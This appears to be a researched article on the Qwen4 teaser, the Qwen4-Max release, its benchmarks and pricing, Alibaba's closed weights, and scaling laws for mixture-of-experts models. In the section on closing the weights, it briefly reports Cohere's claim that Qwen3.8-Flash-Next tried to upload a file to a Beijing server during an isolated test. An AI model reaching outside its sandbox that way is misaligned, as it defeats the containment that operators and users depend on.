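A few lines later, the author explains why Peng has to climb 90,000 li before it can head south. If you pour a cup of water into a hollow in the floor, a mustard seed will float on it like a boat, but the cup itself will run aground because the water is too shallow. In the same way, wind can't carry great wings until enough of it has built up. A cicada and a little dove laugh at Peng for going to so much trouble, since they can fly up to the nearest tree whenever they like.

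Readers have long disagreed about whose side the author is on. The obvious reading is that small creatures can't understand great ones. Guo Xiang, who edited the text around AD 300, thought instead that the dove was as free as Peng, since each flies as far as suits its nature.

凤凰网 also points out that Kun sounds like Qwen. Mandarin speakers pronounce "kun" roughly as "kwun", so the names sound more alike than their spelling suggests, and the blank could stand for either. The designers probably intended the pun, since they left out exactly that word, but this is the site's reading and not an explanation from Alibaba.

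The poster also doesn't support reading the size of the fish as a parameter count or the wind as computing power, even with the plan for 5 to 10 trillion parameters in mind. Its quotation ends before the fish is named, well before the passage about the wind. Taking the giant fish as a hint of a giant model would also have been wrong for Qwen4-Max, whose backbone is no larger than Qwen3.8-Max.

凤凰网 reports that developers abroad spent the night looking up Zhuangzi and Chinese mythology, and that one in Poland wrote an explanation for the others. Developers had already been looking for signs of Qwen4 for months, so the article gives the poster too much credit by calling it the starting point for all the foreign interest in the model.

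### Rumours and other signs of a release

Yotta Labs recorded most of these signs in a running log. The company benefits from interest in new Qwen models, and its log misdates the release of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but the log separates what Alibaba had confirmed from what people were guessing.

The best-documented sign was in the public code of vLLM, the program for running language models. A developer had proposed a change titled "Add qwen4 fuse op", containing fast routines for the sparse attention, the N-gram table and the new connections between layers. The project had also adopted model settings labelled "Qwen4-Exp" from Transformers, a widely used library of model code. Yotta Labs considered this the strongest hint that the release of Qwen4's weights was close, because similar preparations had preceded the release of Qwen3.8's weights.

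But vLLM needed routines like these anyway for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had been public since August. The code confirmed the design Alibaba had already disclosed for Qwen4, but gave little indication of the date and even less of whether Alibaba would publish the weights. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and by 24 November it had not published any for the smaller Qwen4 models either.

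The day after the teaser, Alibaba Cloud announced a model called Qoduck in Qoder, its coding tool. Individual users could try it for free every day for a limited time, but Alibaba Cloud did not disclose where the model came from. Testers took it for a preview of Qwen4, partly because of its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Each model family splits text in its own way, so a matching tokenizer is fairly good evidence that a model belongs to the Qwen family. But developers often keep the same tokenizer for several generations, so Qoduck, though likely a Qwen model, could have been another version of Qwen3.8.

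The evidence for Kalmia is weaker. A model with this codename appeared around 22 October on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Testers attributed it to Qwen because of its style, but models from different companies often write alike. Arena warns against treating a codename as confirmation, and Alibaba did not comment.

Qwen3.5, however, had appeared on Arena as Karp-001 and Karp-002 before its release in February 2026, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning in *Qwen 3.5 Emerges; ByteDance and DeepSeek Set to Release Flagship LLMs*. This makes it plausible that Alibaba would test Qwen4 there under another name. But other companies also test unreleased models on Arena this way, so the precedent doesn't show that Kalmia is Qwen4.

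The report from Amsterdam is hearsay. People who attended an Alibaba Cloud event there on 29 October said that an executive had told them "Qwen4 next week". Alibaba did not confirm this. Only the poster appeared the following week, and the preview opened on the Wednesday after that. If the executive did say this, he or she was a few days early or perhaps meant the teaser.

The least reliable claim came from a YouTube channel, which in July predicted a September launch and described experimental models that could generate 3D objects. There was no launch in September. Early users did get Qwen4 to build elaborate 3D scenes, but they did so by having it write programs. Other strong coding models can do this too, so the resemblance to the channel's description hardly proves that the channel had inside information.

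### The prediction market

Traders also bet on Qwen4's release date in a prediction market. A contract in such a market typically pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 83 cents implies a probability of about 83%. In early September, prices implied a 44% chance of a release before 1 October. On 23 October, they implied an 83% chance of a release before 1 November. Qwen4 had not been released by either date.

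An 83% forecast should fail about one time in six, so a single miss doesn't discredit the market. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The two forecasts score 0.44² ≈ 0.19 and 0.83² ≈ 0.69, an average of 0.44, while answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25. Two forecasts about the same model are too few to judge the market by, but they give no reason to trust it more than a coin toss.

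The price was not independent evidence either, because traders had presumably read the same rumours as everyone else. Kalmia had appeared on Arena only about a day before the 83% reading. Treating the price as further support for the testers' view would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

### Guesses by people who had used the model

Some developers got access to Qwen4 before the public preview. One of them spent two hours having it build a 3D model of the White House with 68 rooms, all of which users could enter. 凤凰网 quotes the developer as saying the result would be very good "if this is only Qwen4 27B". Another had it write a prototype of a game like Minecraft in just under three hours and said that using Qwen4 sometimes felt like using Anthropic's Fable 5.

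Judging by the White House comment, even someone with hours of hands-on experience couldn't tell whether the model was Qwen4-Max or one with 27 billion parameters, about a ninetieth the size. The quality of a model's work gives only a vague idea of its size, so these demonstrations could not reveal the size that the poster had left out.

### How soon models followed earlier teasers

The Qwen team had used a poster before. On Monday 18 May it published one with its mascot, a capybara, and promised the answer at Alibaba Cloud's summit that Wednesday, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba hints Qwen3.7 AI model launch to step up AI race* (2026). The answer was easy to guess because previews of Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus were already available on Arena under their own names. Qwen3.7-Max came out the same month.

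The post of 19 July, which The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reproduces, stated Qwen3.8's name and size outright instead of posing a riddle. The finished model followed 15 days after the post, and the weights of the Max version 24 days after it.

The preview opened five days after the November poster, and the finished model came out ten days after it. The poster contained the least information of the three announcements, but the wait for a finished model was shorter than in July. That wait was at most 15 days in all three cases, which suggests that the Qwen team posts teasers only when a model is almost ready. Statements about the longer-term roadmap are a much poorer guide to timing, as Liu's "very soon" in September meant a wait of almost eight weeks.

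### "Qwen4 is coming": the preview of 11 November

At 10 a.m. Beijing time on 11 November, the Qwen account posted "Qwen4 is coming," using the name that had been missing from the poster. 钛媒体's *Qwen4-Max预览版已首发上线阿里Token Plan* reported the news at 10:24, adding that a preview of Qwen4-Max was already available.

Developers could access the preview through Token Plan, an Alibaba subscription with a single allowance that they can use in various coding and agent tools. The preview was not available at the usual price per token, according to マイナビニュース, a Japanese news site. Alibaba also added it to several of its products, including Qoder and the Qwen app.

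The preview opened on Singles' Day, the shopping festival that Alibaba started in 2009. Token Plan customers paid 20% of the normal price for a limited time, and new customers paid 10%, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max预览版* (2026). The discount helps attract testers but does not indicate what the model costs to run.

Alibaba planned to withdraw the preview after 25 November. Reports differ on whether the model could change before then. 凤凰网 warned that previews may receive continual updates. This matches the general rule in Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy*, which describes preview models as a way to try out new capabilities and collect feedback. However, マイナビニュース reports that Alibaba Cloud promised not to change this preview before the end date. That helped anyone comparing results from different days, but a model available for only two weeks was unsuitable for a finished product.

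According to Alibaba's documentation, the preview could take in up to a million tokens, including images and video, and produce up to 393,216, including those it used for reasoning. Alibaba said that Qwen4 had made progress on practical tasks, but did not name the tests or publish any scores.

Without official results, reviewers relied on their own tests. 三北 (2026), in *实测千问4预览版*, asked for an animation of a pelican on a bicycle. The pedals and wheels moved correctly, but the road markings moved in the wrong direction. In a more elaborate test, the model had to look up a current television show and create a short animation in which two of the show's participants reconcile. The model took about 14 minutes and worked a running joke from the show into the dialogue, but the animation showed one participant speaking the other's words.

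三北 also noted that Qwen4-27B, the small model many developers had hoped for, was missing. Developers could run a model of that size on their own hardware, but the Max preview was available only through Alibaba. The preview was shorter than planned because Alibaba released the finished Qwen4-Max on 16 November, nine days before the scheduled end.

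## Qwen4-Max, the model that followed the teaser

Alibaba released the finished Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. Its backbone is the same size as Qwen3.8-Max, but the model uses a quarter fewer parameters for each token.

In addition to its backbone, Qwen4-Max has an N-gram embedding table, which Yotta Labs puts at 328 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-Max had no such table, so whether Qwen4-Max is larger depends on whether the table's parameters are counted.

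| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion | none |
| N-gram embeddings | none | 328 billion | new |
| Everything stored | 2.4 trillion | about 2.7 trillion | +14% |
| Active per token | 95 billion | 71 billion | −25% |

The 2.4 trillion count is more useful for estimating how many accelerators the model needs, because an operator can keep the table in a server's ordinary memory, where it would take up about 656 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The 2.7 trillion count is the right one for working out how much data Alibaba has to store. Even the smallest model in the planned range, at 5 trillion parameters, would be 1.8 times as large as Qwen4-Max with the table included, so the growth that Alibaba announced in September did not begin with Qwen4.

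Alibaba has not explained how it reduced the active parameters. According to TecAdmin, it had published neither a technical report nor a model card at launch, so the number of layers and experts is unknown. A modest change to the older model could be enough. Qwen3.8-Max selects ten experts of about 50 million parameters in each of its 92 layers, so selecting five would save about 23 billion active parameters, almost exactly the difference between the two models. Alibaba may equally well have made the experts or the attention layers smaller.

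The reduction also lowers the compute needed for training. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, Qwen4-Max took about a quarter less, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed the token count for either.

### Prices and limits

Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens in Alibaba's Singapore and Virginia regions. The September version of Qwen3.8-Max costs $2 and $6, according to Artificial Analysis. Both prices fell by a quarter, as did the number of active parameters. This could be a coincidence, since competition also affects prices, but less arithmetic per token makes a lower price easier to sustain.

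Customers pay for the model's reasoning as output, as Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026) reports. By default, the model reasons at length before answering, so even a one-line answer can be expensive unless the customer turns reasoning off.

The price of repeated input fell much more steeply. When a program sends the same text again, Alibaba can reuse the stored results of processing it the first time (caching) and charge less. Mint lists prices for Qwen4-Max starting at $0.075 per million cached tokens. For the September version of Qwen3.8-Max, Artificial Analysis lists a cache discount of 88%, which brings the price to about $0.24 per million. The discount matters a lot for agents, which repeatedly send much of the same text. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.8-Max read about 97 tokens for each one it wrote.

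The context window holds a million tokens, including the input, the reasoning and the answer. TecAdmin lists a maximum input of 983,616 tokens when reasoning is on. An input of that length leaves only 16,384 tokens for the reasoning and the answer, although the model can write up to 262,144 when there is room.

### Alibaba's own tests

Alibaba's main evidence that Qwen4-Max improves on Qwen3.8-Max comes from Work360, its own test of professional tasks from 721 specialised fields. Qwen4-Max scored 52.69, compared with 47.74 for Qwen3.8-Max. It also used 35% fewer tokens, and the average cost per task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67.

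Using fewer tokens explains only part of the lower cost. If Alibaba charged $2 and $6 for the older model, using 35% fewer tokens at prices a quarter lower would bring the cost down to about $2.16. The much lower price of cached input probably accounts for most of the rest. So perhaps half of the cost reduction comes from Alibaba's lower prices rather than from the model, and Alibaba could raise those prices again at any time.

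Alibaba also published results on 16 benchmarks, comparing the model with several competitors. News reports concentrated on coding. Mint's headline, for example, has Qwen4-Max beating OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in coding. That is true of DeepSWE 1.1:

| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 75.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.2 |
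| Qwen3.8-Max | 69.3 |

The top four are within 1.5 points of one another, too close to tell which is best at programming. The lead of more than six points over Qwen3.8-Max is more meaningful.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests models on tasks they complete by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). It used 49% fewer tokens on the benchmark than Qwen3.8-Max. The gap of almost 19 points to Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model, is hard to reconcile with the claim that Qwen4-Max leads in coding. Qwen4-Max is better described as level with the best models on one kind of programming task and clearly behind on another.

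Scores and costs also depend on the reasoning effort, which customers can set to low, high (the default) or xhigh. Alibaba measured the savings on Work360 at high, but it measured the benchmark scores in its launch charts at xhigh, where the model normally reasons for longer and costs more. Customers are therefore unlikely to get the best scores and the lowest costs at the same time.

Some of the other results are demonstrations. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) describes one from car manufacturing, where programming a machine tool by hand took about 475 minutes. With Qwen4-Max it took 24 minutes, because before any machining began, the model found places where the tool would have cut away too much or too little. In another, the model designed and improved 24 candidate molecules for Alzheimer's research, using software tools 454 times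 and running 3,239 evaluations. This work was all computational, so it doesn't show that any of the molecules works as a drug.

In a third demonstration, the model spent 48 continuous hours searching for a coolant for future semiconductor chips and found a molecule that an experiment then verified, Mint reports. This is the most impressive of the three demonstrations because the result was tested outside the computer. It still provides little evidence of how Qwen4-Max compares with its rivals, because Alibaba did not give them the same task.

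### Independent results

Artificial Analysis gives Qwen4-Max a score of 43 on its Intelligence Index. The current version of the index combines nine tests, five of which measure how well a model works as an agent, for instance in business software or open-source programming projects. The scores and costs below come from Artificial Analysis' *Alibaba Cloud*, a comparison of the models that Alibaba's cloud offers.

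| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (September version) | 34 | $10.02 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 29 | $0.57 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (highest effort) | 20 | $3.53 | 39.0 |

(The $1.14 per task for Qwen3.8-Max in August comes from an earlier version of the index and is not comparable.)

These figures confirm Alibaba's central claim. Qwen4-Max did considerably better than its predecessor for about a third of the cost, with a backbone of the same size. The saving is larger than the one Alibaba reported on Work360, partly because the older model was unusually wordy. It wrote 151 million tokens in the tests, against a median of 65.8 million for comparable models.

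Qwen4-Max scores 43 on the index, slightly behind Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, and far behind Anthropic's best, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65. Qwen3.8-Max was also slightly behind Moonshot's best model in August. Artificial Analysis gives a median of 44 for models comparable to Qwen3.8-Max, a point above Qwen4-Max's score.

Qwen4-Max is also slow, taking nearly three times as long per task as the median of 11.7 minutes for those models. The first word of its answer appears after about 148 seconds, including reasoning time, compared with about 93 seconds for the September version of Qwen3.8-Max. The delay hardly matters for a task that runs unattended overnight, but someone who asks a quick question will notice it.

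Many developers may prefer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It scores 14 points lower than Qwen4-Max, but it costs about a sixth as much per task, takes the same time, and has public weights.

Alibaba says Qwen4-Max also ranked sixth on Code Arena, where people compare programs written by different models and vote for the one they prefer. Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth in Text Arena and second in Vision Arena at its launch, according to Alibaba, but those rankings cover different kinds of work, so the numbers do not show a decline. Voters judge after a fairly short look, so they can prefer an attractive web page to one with more reliable code. That may be why Qwen4-Max does better on Code Arena than on Terminal-Bench.

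### Safeguards against misuse

Alibaba gave more attention to security than at earlier launches. It sorted its cybersecurity training data by the intent of each task, keeping material about finding and fixing software flaws and removing material about attacks.

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in a system, and Alibaba advertises Qwen4-Max as good at finding them. Filtering probably makes the model less useful for the later steps of an attack, such as writing a program that exploits a flaw, but it can't stop an attacker from using the model to find one. To prevent that, Alibaba relies on the model to refuse requests that would help with an attack.

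As a second measure, Alibaba added checks for security problems to the usual tests of whether a program works when it trained the model on software engineering. Suppose the model writes a search box for an online shop. An ordinary test enters "red shoes" and checks whether red shoes come up. A program can pass this test and still be vulnerable to code injection, in which an attacker types a database command into the box and the shop's computer carries it out. Training that rewards only working programs does not reward the model for preventing this. Singh reports that the checks also cover memory-handling errors and faulty access controls, which let users see data they shouldn't.

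Alibaba also added safety data and further post-training to reduce the risk that the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is difficult to judge how well any of these measures work without test results. Keeping the weights private helps, because Alibaba can watch for misuse and block customers, while anyone who has a model's weights can remove much of its tendency to refuse with some additional training.

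### A break with earlier practice, or a return to it?

Closed weights were normal for most of the Max line's history, though Stan describes them as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, written a few months earlier, describes a shift from open to closed models at Alibaba and lists Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max as examples. Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, and Quartz (2026) noted at its launch that Alibaba had never before released a model of that size with open weights.

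Both descriptions are therefore half right. Qwen4-Max is a break from its immediate predecessor but a return to the line's usual practice since January 2025. Developers who had taken August as the start of a new policy had reason to be disappointed.

The return to proprietary models began before Qwen4. Artificial Analysis lists the September version of Qwen3.8-Max as proprietary, and only the original 2.4-trillion-parameter model as open. The label "0902" suggests that Alibaba finished the update on 2 September, three weeks after it published the original weights, so its best model was open for about that long.

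### Possible reasons for closing the weights

Alibaba does not appear to have given a reason for keeping the weights private. The Straits Times connects the new security measures with a series of incidents that raised concerns about open-weight models and cyberattacks, and adds that Tencent and Moonshot had taken similar steps. Security is therefore a plausible motive for withholding the weights too, but the article doesn't report Alibaba saying so. Other Chinese companies are also weighing whether to publish weights, and TechNode reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for publishing those of its most capable model.

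One of the incidents involved Qwen directly. Stan reports that in October the AI company Cohere said Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. The accusation is serious, but it is a poor argument for closing the weights. People who run an open model on their own machines can cut it off from the internet, while customers of Qwen4-Max have to send their text to Alibaba's servers. The timing doesn't fit well either, since Alibaba had already kept the September update private before Cohere made the accusation.

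The commercial explanation is simpler. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* suggests that Alibaba wants its best models to bring in revenue instead of reaching as many people as possible. It notes that the company had also started charging for Qwen Code, its command-line coding tool, and that the change followed turnover in the Qwen team's leadership. The article is about an earlier model, but the reasoning applies equally to Qwen4-Max. Once the weights are public, any cloud provider with enough hardware can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. The conditions in the Qwen3.8-Max licence show that Alibaba was already worried about this in August.

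Alibaba probably published those weights because of competition. While it kept its best models private, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) took turns producing the strongest open model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Alibaba won back developers' attention by publishing its flagship soon after Kimi K3, and it might do so again if it fell behind, even while still thinking mainly about revenue. According to Mint, keeping the flagship closed and the smaller models open lets Alibaba sell its best model while developers go on building with Qwen.

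Security and revenue could both have been reasons to keep the model closed. But revenue explains more of the record, including the closed models from before the incidents.

### What developers lose

Most developers lack the hardware to run a model the size of Qwen4-Max, so its closed weights affect them mainly through price and availability. Several companies can host an open model and compete on price, but Alibaba alone decides what Qwen4-Max costs and how long it stays available. An operator who has downloaded Qwen3.8-Max can keep using that version for years.

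Location can also be a problem. Exame lists the United States, Germany, Japan, Hong Kong, mainland China and Singapore as regions where Alibaba offers the model. Alibaba Cloud announced two data centres in Brazil in August, but that doesn't mean Qwen4-Max will be available there. A Brazilian hospital that has to keep patient records in the country could run an open model on its own servers, but it may not be able to use Qwen4-Max.

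Companies also can't retrain the model on their own data by changing its weights directly, and researchers can't study how it works inside. In multi-turn conversations, Alibaba returns the model's reasoning in an encrypted block, which the customer's program has to send back unchanged. The encryption makes it harder to find out why an agent made a mistake.

Because Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, nobody outside Alibaba can count its parameters, as users did for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from its published files. The figures of 2.4 trillion, 71 billion and 328 billion therefore all depend on what the company chose to disclose. If Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen4.5 or Qwen5 private, outsiders will have no direct way to check whether Alibaba has reached 5 trillion parameters.

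Qwen4-Max accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so developers can often switch between it and another provider's model without rewriting much of a program.

### The first small Qwen4 model with open weights

On 4 December, 18 days after launching Qwen4-Max, Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first of the smaller open models it had promised. Its language model has 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active per token. The 35 billion excludes the n-gram embeddings and a component that predicts several tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

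The open model has roughly a seventieth as many parameters as the backbone of Qwen4-Max, but in some respects it leaves out less than the open version of Qwen3.8-Max did. It accepts images and video as well as text, its context window holds more than a million tokens without any adjustment, and users can turn its reasoning off. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use without the special conditions that Alibaba attached to Qwen3.8-Max.

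IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports that a compressed version can run on a single graphics card. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte card with some room for the text, provided that the N-gram table stays in the computer's ordinary memory. Qwen has also published an 8-bit version, which would need about twice as much memory.

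According to Alibaba's announcement, the model beats Qwen3.8-27B in most tests and matches the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash in some abilities. Because Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, the new model needs only about a ninth of its computation per token, though it needs somewhat more memory. For developers who had hoped for a Qwen4-27B, it is a reasonable substitute on a single card, and probably faster.

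The promise from November covered only smaller models of the Qwen4 series, and Alibaba has made none for Qwen4.5 or Qwen5.

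## Whether more parameters make better models

In September, Liu defended the plan for larger models by saying that a basic model's intelligence still depends on computing power, data and size. Experiments partly support this. A large model usually does better than a small one trained in the same way, but each further gain takes a bigger increase in size. In recent Qwen models, better methods seem to have mattered at least as much as extra parameters.

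### Scaling laws for dense models

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained dense language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or training compute. Developers can fit such curves, called scaling laws, to a series of small models and predict the loss of a far larger one before paying to train it. The 2020 results implied that a lab with more compute should use most of it on a bigger model and relatively little on extra text.

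Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in 2022. They described the loss with this formula:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two parts shrink as the model and its training text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

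DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Chinchilla, trained with a similar amount of compute, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and it did beat Gopher on most tests, because Gopher's extra parameters could not make up for its shortage of text.

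The exponent α determines how quickly the gains from size shrink. Doubling the parameters divides their part of the loss by 2^0.34, or about 1.27, so each doubling removes about a fifth of it. Going from 70 to 140 billion parameters would lower the loss by 0.018, and going from 140 to 280 billion would lower it by another 0.014.

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, repeated the analysis for mixture-of-experts models. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that model size, measured as computation per token, and training data should grow about equally. With ten times the compute, the best model does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token and trains on about 3.1 times as many tokens. Alibaba's figure of 5 to 10 trillion instead counts total parameters.

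### Adding experts without adding computation

For Alibaba's plan, then, it matters how far the loss falls when a developer adds experts but keeps the number used per token the same. Moonshot tested this on small models before it built Kimi K2, and *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports the results. Every version ran eight selected experts and one shared expert per token, but the number the router could choose from varied. The table shows the compute each version needed to reach the same loss, with the 64-expert version set to 100.

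| Experts to choose from | Compute for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 64 | 100 |
| 128 | 82 |
| 256 | 68 |
| 384 | 59 |

The first 64 extra experts save 18 percentage points of compute, the next 128 save 14, and the 128 after that save 9. Each doubling saves about 17 to 18% of the remaining compute, but it takes twice as many new experts as the previous doubling. The loss was still falling at 512 experts, the most the team tried, but Moonshot chose 384 for Kimi K2 because more would have made the model harder and more expensive to run.

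Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models, the largest with 28 billion parameters. They varied the share of experts in use from 100% down to 0.8% without changing the computation per token, and 0.8% gave the lowest loss at every compute budget. They checked their results on a new model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. After training on a trillion tokens, it did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text, using about a seventh of the computation.

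Idle parameters therefore improve a model, but much less than active ones do. Ant's new model needed nearly three times as many total parameters as the dense model to match it.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) builds this into the formula from 2022:

**loss = e + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β + c ÷ (1 − S)^λ + j ÷ ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)**

N is now the total number of parameters, and S, the sparsity, is close to 1 when nearly all of the model is idle. The last two parts grow as S approaches 1, so leaving more parameters idle raises the loss if nothing else changes. Even so, greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at all five training budgets in the study, because the same compute could then train a much larger model.

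### What 10 trillion parameters might add

Ant's results give a rough idea of what Alibaba could gain by adding experts to Qwen3.8-Max. For a training run of 10²² FLOP and experts of about the best size, Ant's formula simplifies to:

**advantage = 1 ÷ (share of experts in use + 0.0163)^0.65**

The advantage is how many times as much compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss. Qwen3.8-Max uses 11 of 513 experts in each layer, counting the shared one, or about 2.1%. The formula gives an advantage of 1 ÷ (0.0214 + 0.0163)^0.65, or about 8.4.

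| Selectable experts per layer | Total parameters | Advantage over a dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.4 trillion | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | 4.8 trillion | 10.5 |
| 2,048 | 9.5 trillion | 12.1 |
| 4,096 | 19 trillion | 13.2 |

Growing from 2.4 to 4.8 trillion parameters would cut the compute needed for a given loss by about 20%. Going from there to 9.5 trillion would cut it by another 13%, despite adding twice as many parameters. Together, the two steps would be worth about as much as a 43% larger training budget. The advantage can never exceed 14.5, because the 0.0163 stays in the formula even when the share in use is close to zero.

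These numbers extrapolate far beyond the data. Ant derived its formula from runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training a flagship model probably takes tens of thousands of times as much compute. Tian and colleagues also found that the advantage of sparse models grows with the training budget, so the real gain could be larger. If Alibaba also increases the active parameters, as it did between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, the model should improve more.

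A shortage of text could reduce the gain. An expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. If Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3-Max, each selectable expert would receive an average of 0.7 trillion tokens with 512 experts per layer but less than 0.2 trillion with 2,048.

Repeating the same text is a poor remedy for a shortage of training data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models do when data is repeated, meaning that they memorise more of the text instead of learning patterns that help with new text. The models in these experiments had at most a billion active parameters. Rewording the text works better. The Kimi Team trained an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text and then asked it short factual questions. It answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, and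 28.9% after one pass over ten versions that a language model had reworded.

Hardware also limits the benefit of adding experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with more experts, the router has more to score, and the chips have to move more weights and keep track of more messages. The arithmetic also breaks up into small pieces, which chips process inefficiently. A model that needs 20% less arithmetic to reach a given loss may therefore cut training time by much less than 20%.

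### Comparing Qwen models of different sizes

Alibaba's own models allow a cruder test. Qwen3.8-Max has about 89 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the two were only six points apart on the Intelligence Index in August. By November, Artificial Analysis had moved to a version of the index with harder tests.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | August index | November index |
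|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 52 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 58 | 34 (September version) |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion (backbone) | 71 billion | – | 43 |

Qwen 3.8 27B's August score was remarkable for a model with only 27 billion parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that it was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. It was also five points ahead of Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba's flagship until that summer.

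On the harder tests, however, the gap between the two Qwen3.8 models grew from 6 points to 14. Part of the reason is that Alibaba had trained Qwen3.8-Max further in the meantime. But easy tests also hide differences between models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe test scores with an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))**

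Suppose one model is one unit more capable than another. On a test two units below the weaker model's level, the weaker model scores 88% and the stronger one 95%. On a test at the weaker model's level, they score 50% and 73%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 7 points on the easier test and 23 on the harder one. The August index may therefore have made the small model look closer to the large one than it was.

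Qwen4-Max and the September version of Qwen3.8-Max are nearly the same size. Their scores are comparable because both come from the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, 5.0.2. Qwen4-Max scored nine points higher with fewer active parameters. The only parameters it is known to have added are in its N-gram table, and such a table brought modest gains at best in Qwen's own experiments. Most of the nine points must have come from better training data, training methods or architecture.

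An 89-fold increase is about six and a half doublings, so the 14-point gap works out to roughly two points per doubling. By this rough calculation, growing from 2.4 to 10 trillion parameters, which is about two doublings, would add four or five points. That is about half of what Qwen4-Max gained without growing.

Two models are far too few to establish such a rate, and these two differ in more than size. Alibaba has not disclosed their training data. Qwen3.8-27B is dense, so Qwen3.8-Max does only about 3.5 times as much computation per token. Qwen3.8-27B may also have learned from Qwen3.8-Max, in which case its score depends partly on the larger model's 2.4 trillion parameters.

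An index like this can also fail to measure what large models are best at. A model has to store facts in its parameters, and a small model has less room for them, so it presumably loses rare facts first. It might write a program as well as a large model but be wrong about an uncommon drug interaction or the rules of a minor tax. Only one of the nine tests in the index, AA-Omniscience, focuses on factual knowledge. Most of the others test practical work or reasoning, where a smaller model can often make up for missing knowledge by looking things up or reasoning for longer.

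### Progress from better methods

Evidence from other companies also suggests that methods have recently mattered more than size. Ho and colleagues, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they combine this scale with data on the compute used to train each model, according to Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

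At that pace, the 43% gain from quadrupling Qwen3.8-Max's experts would equal two to three months of ordinary progress. This comparison is very rough because Ant measured loss while Ho and colleagues measured benchmark scores, and because sparser mixtures of experts are one of the improvements behind the sixfold figure.

At the low end, gains of this kind have made old models cheap to reproduce. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy can now train a slightly better model in about three hours for $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips became better and cheaper.

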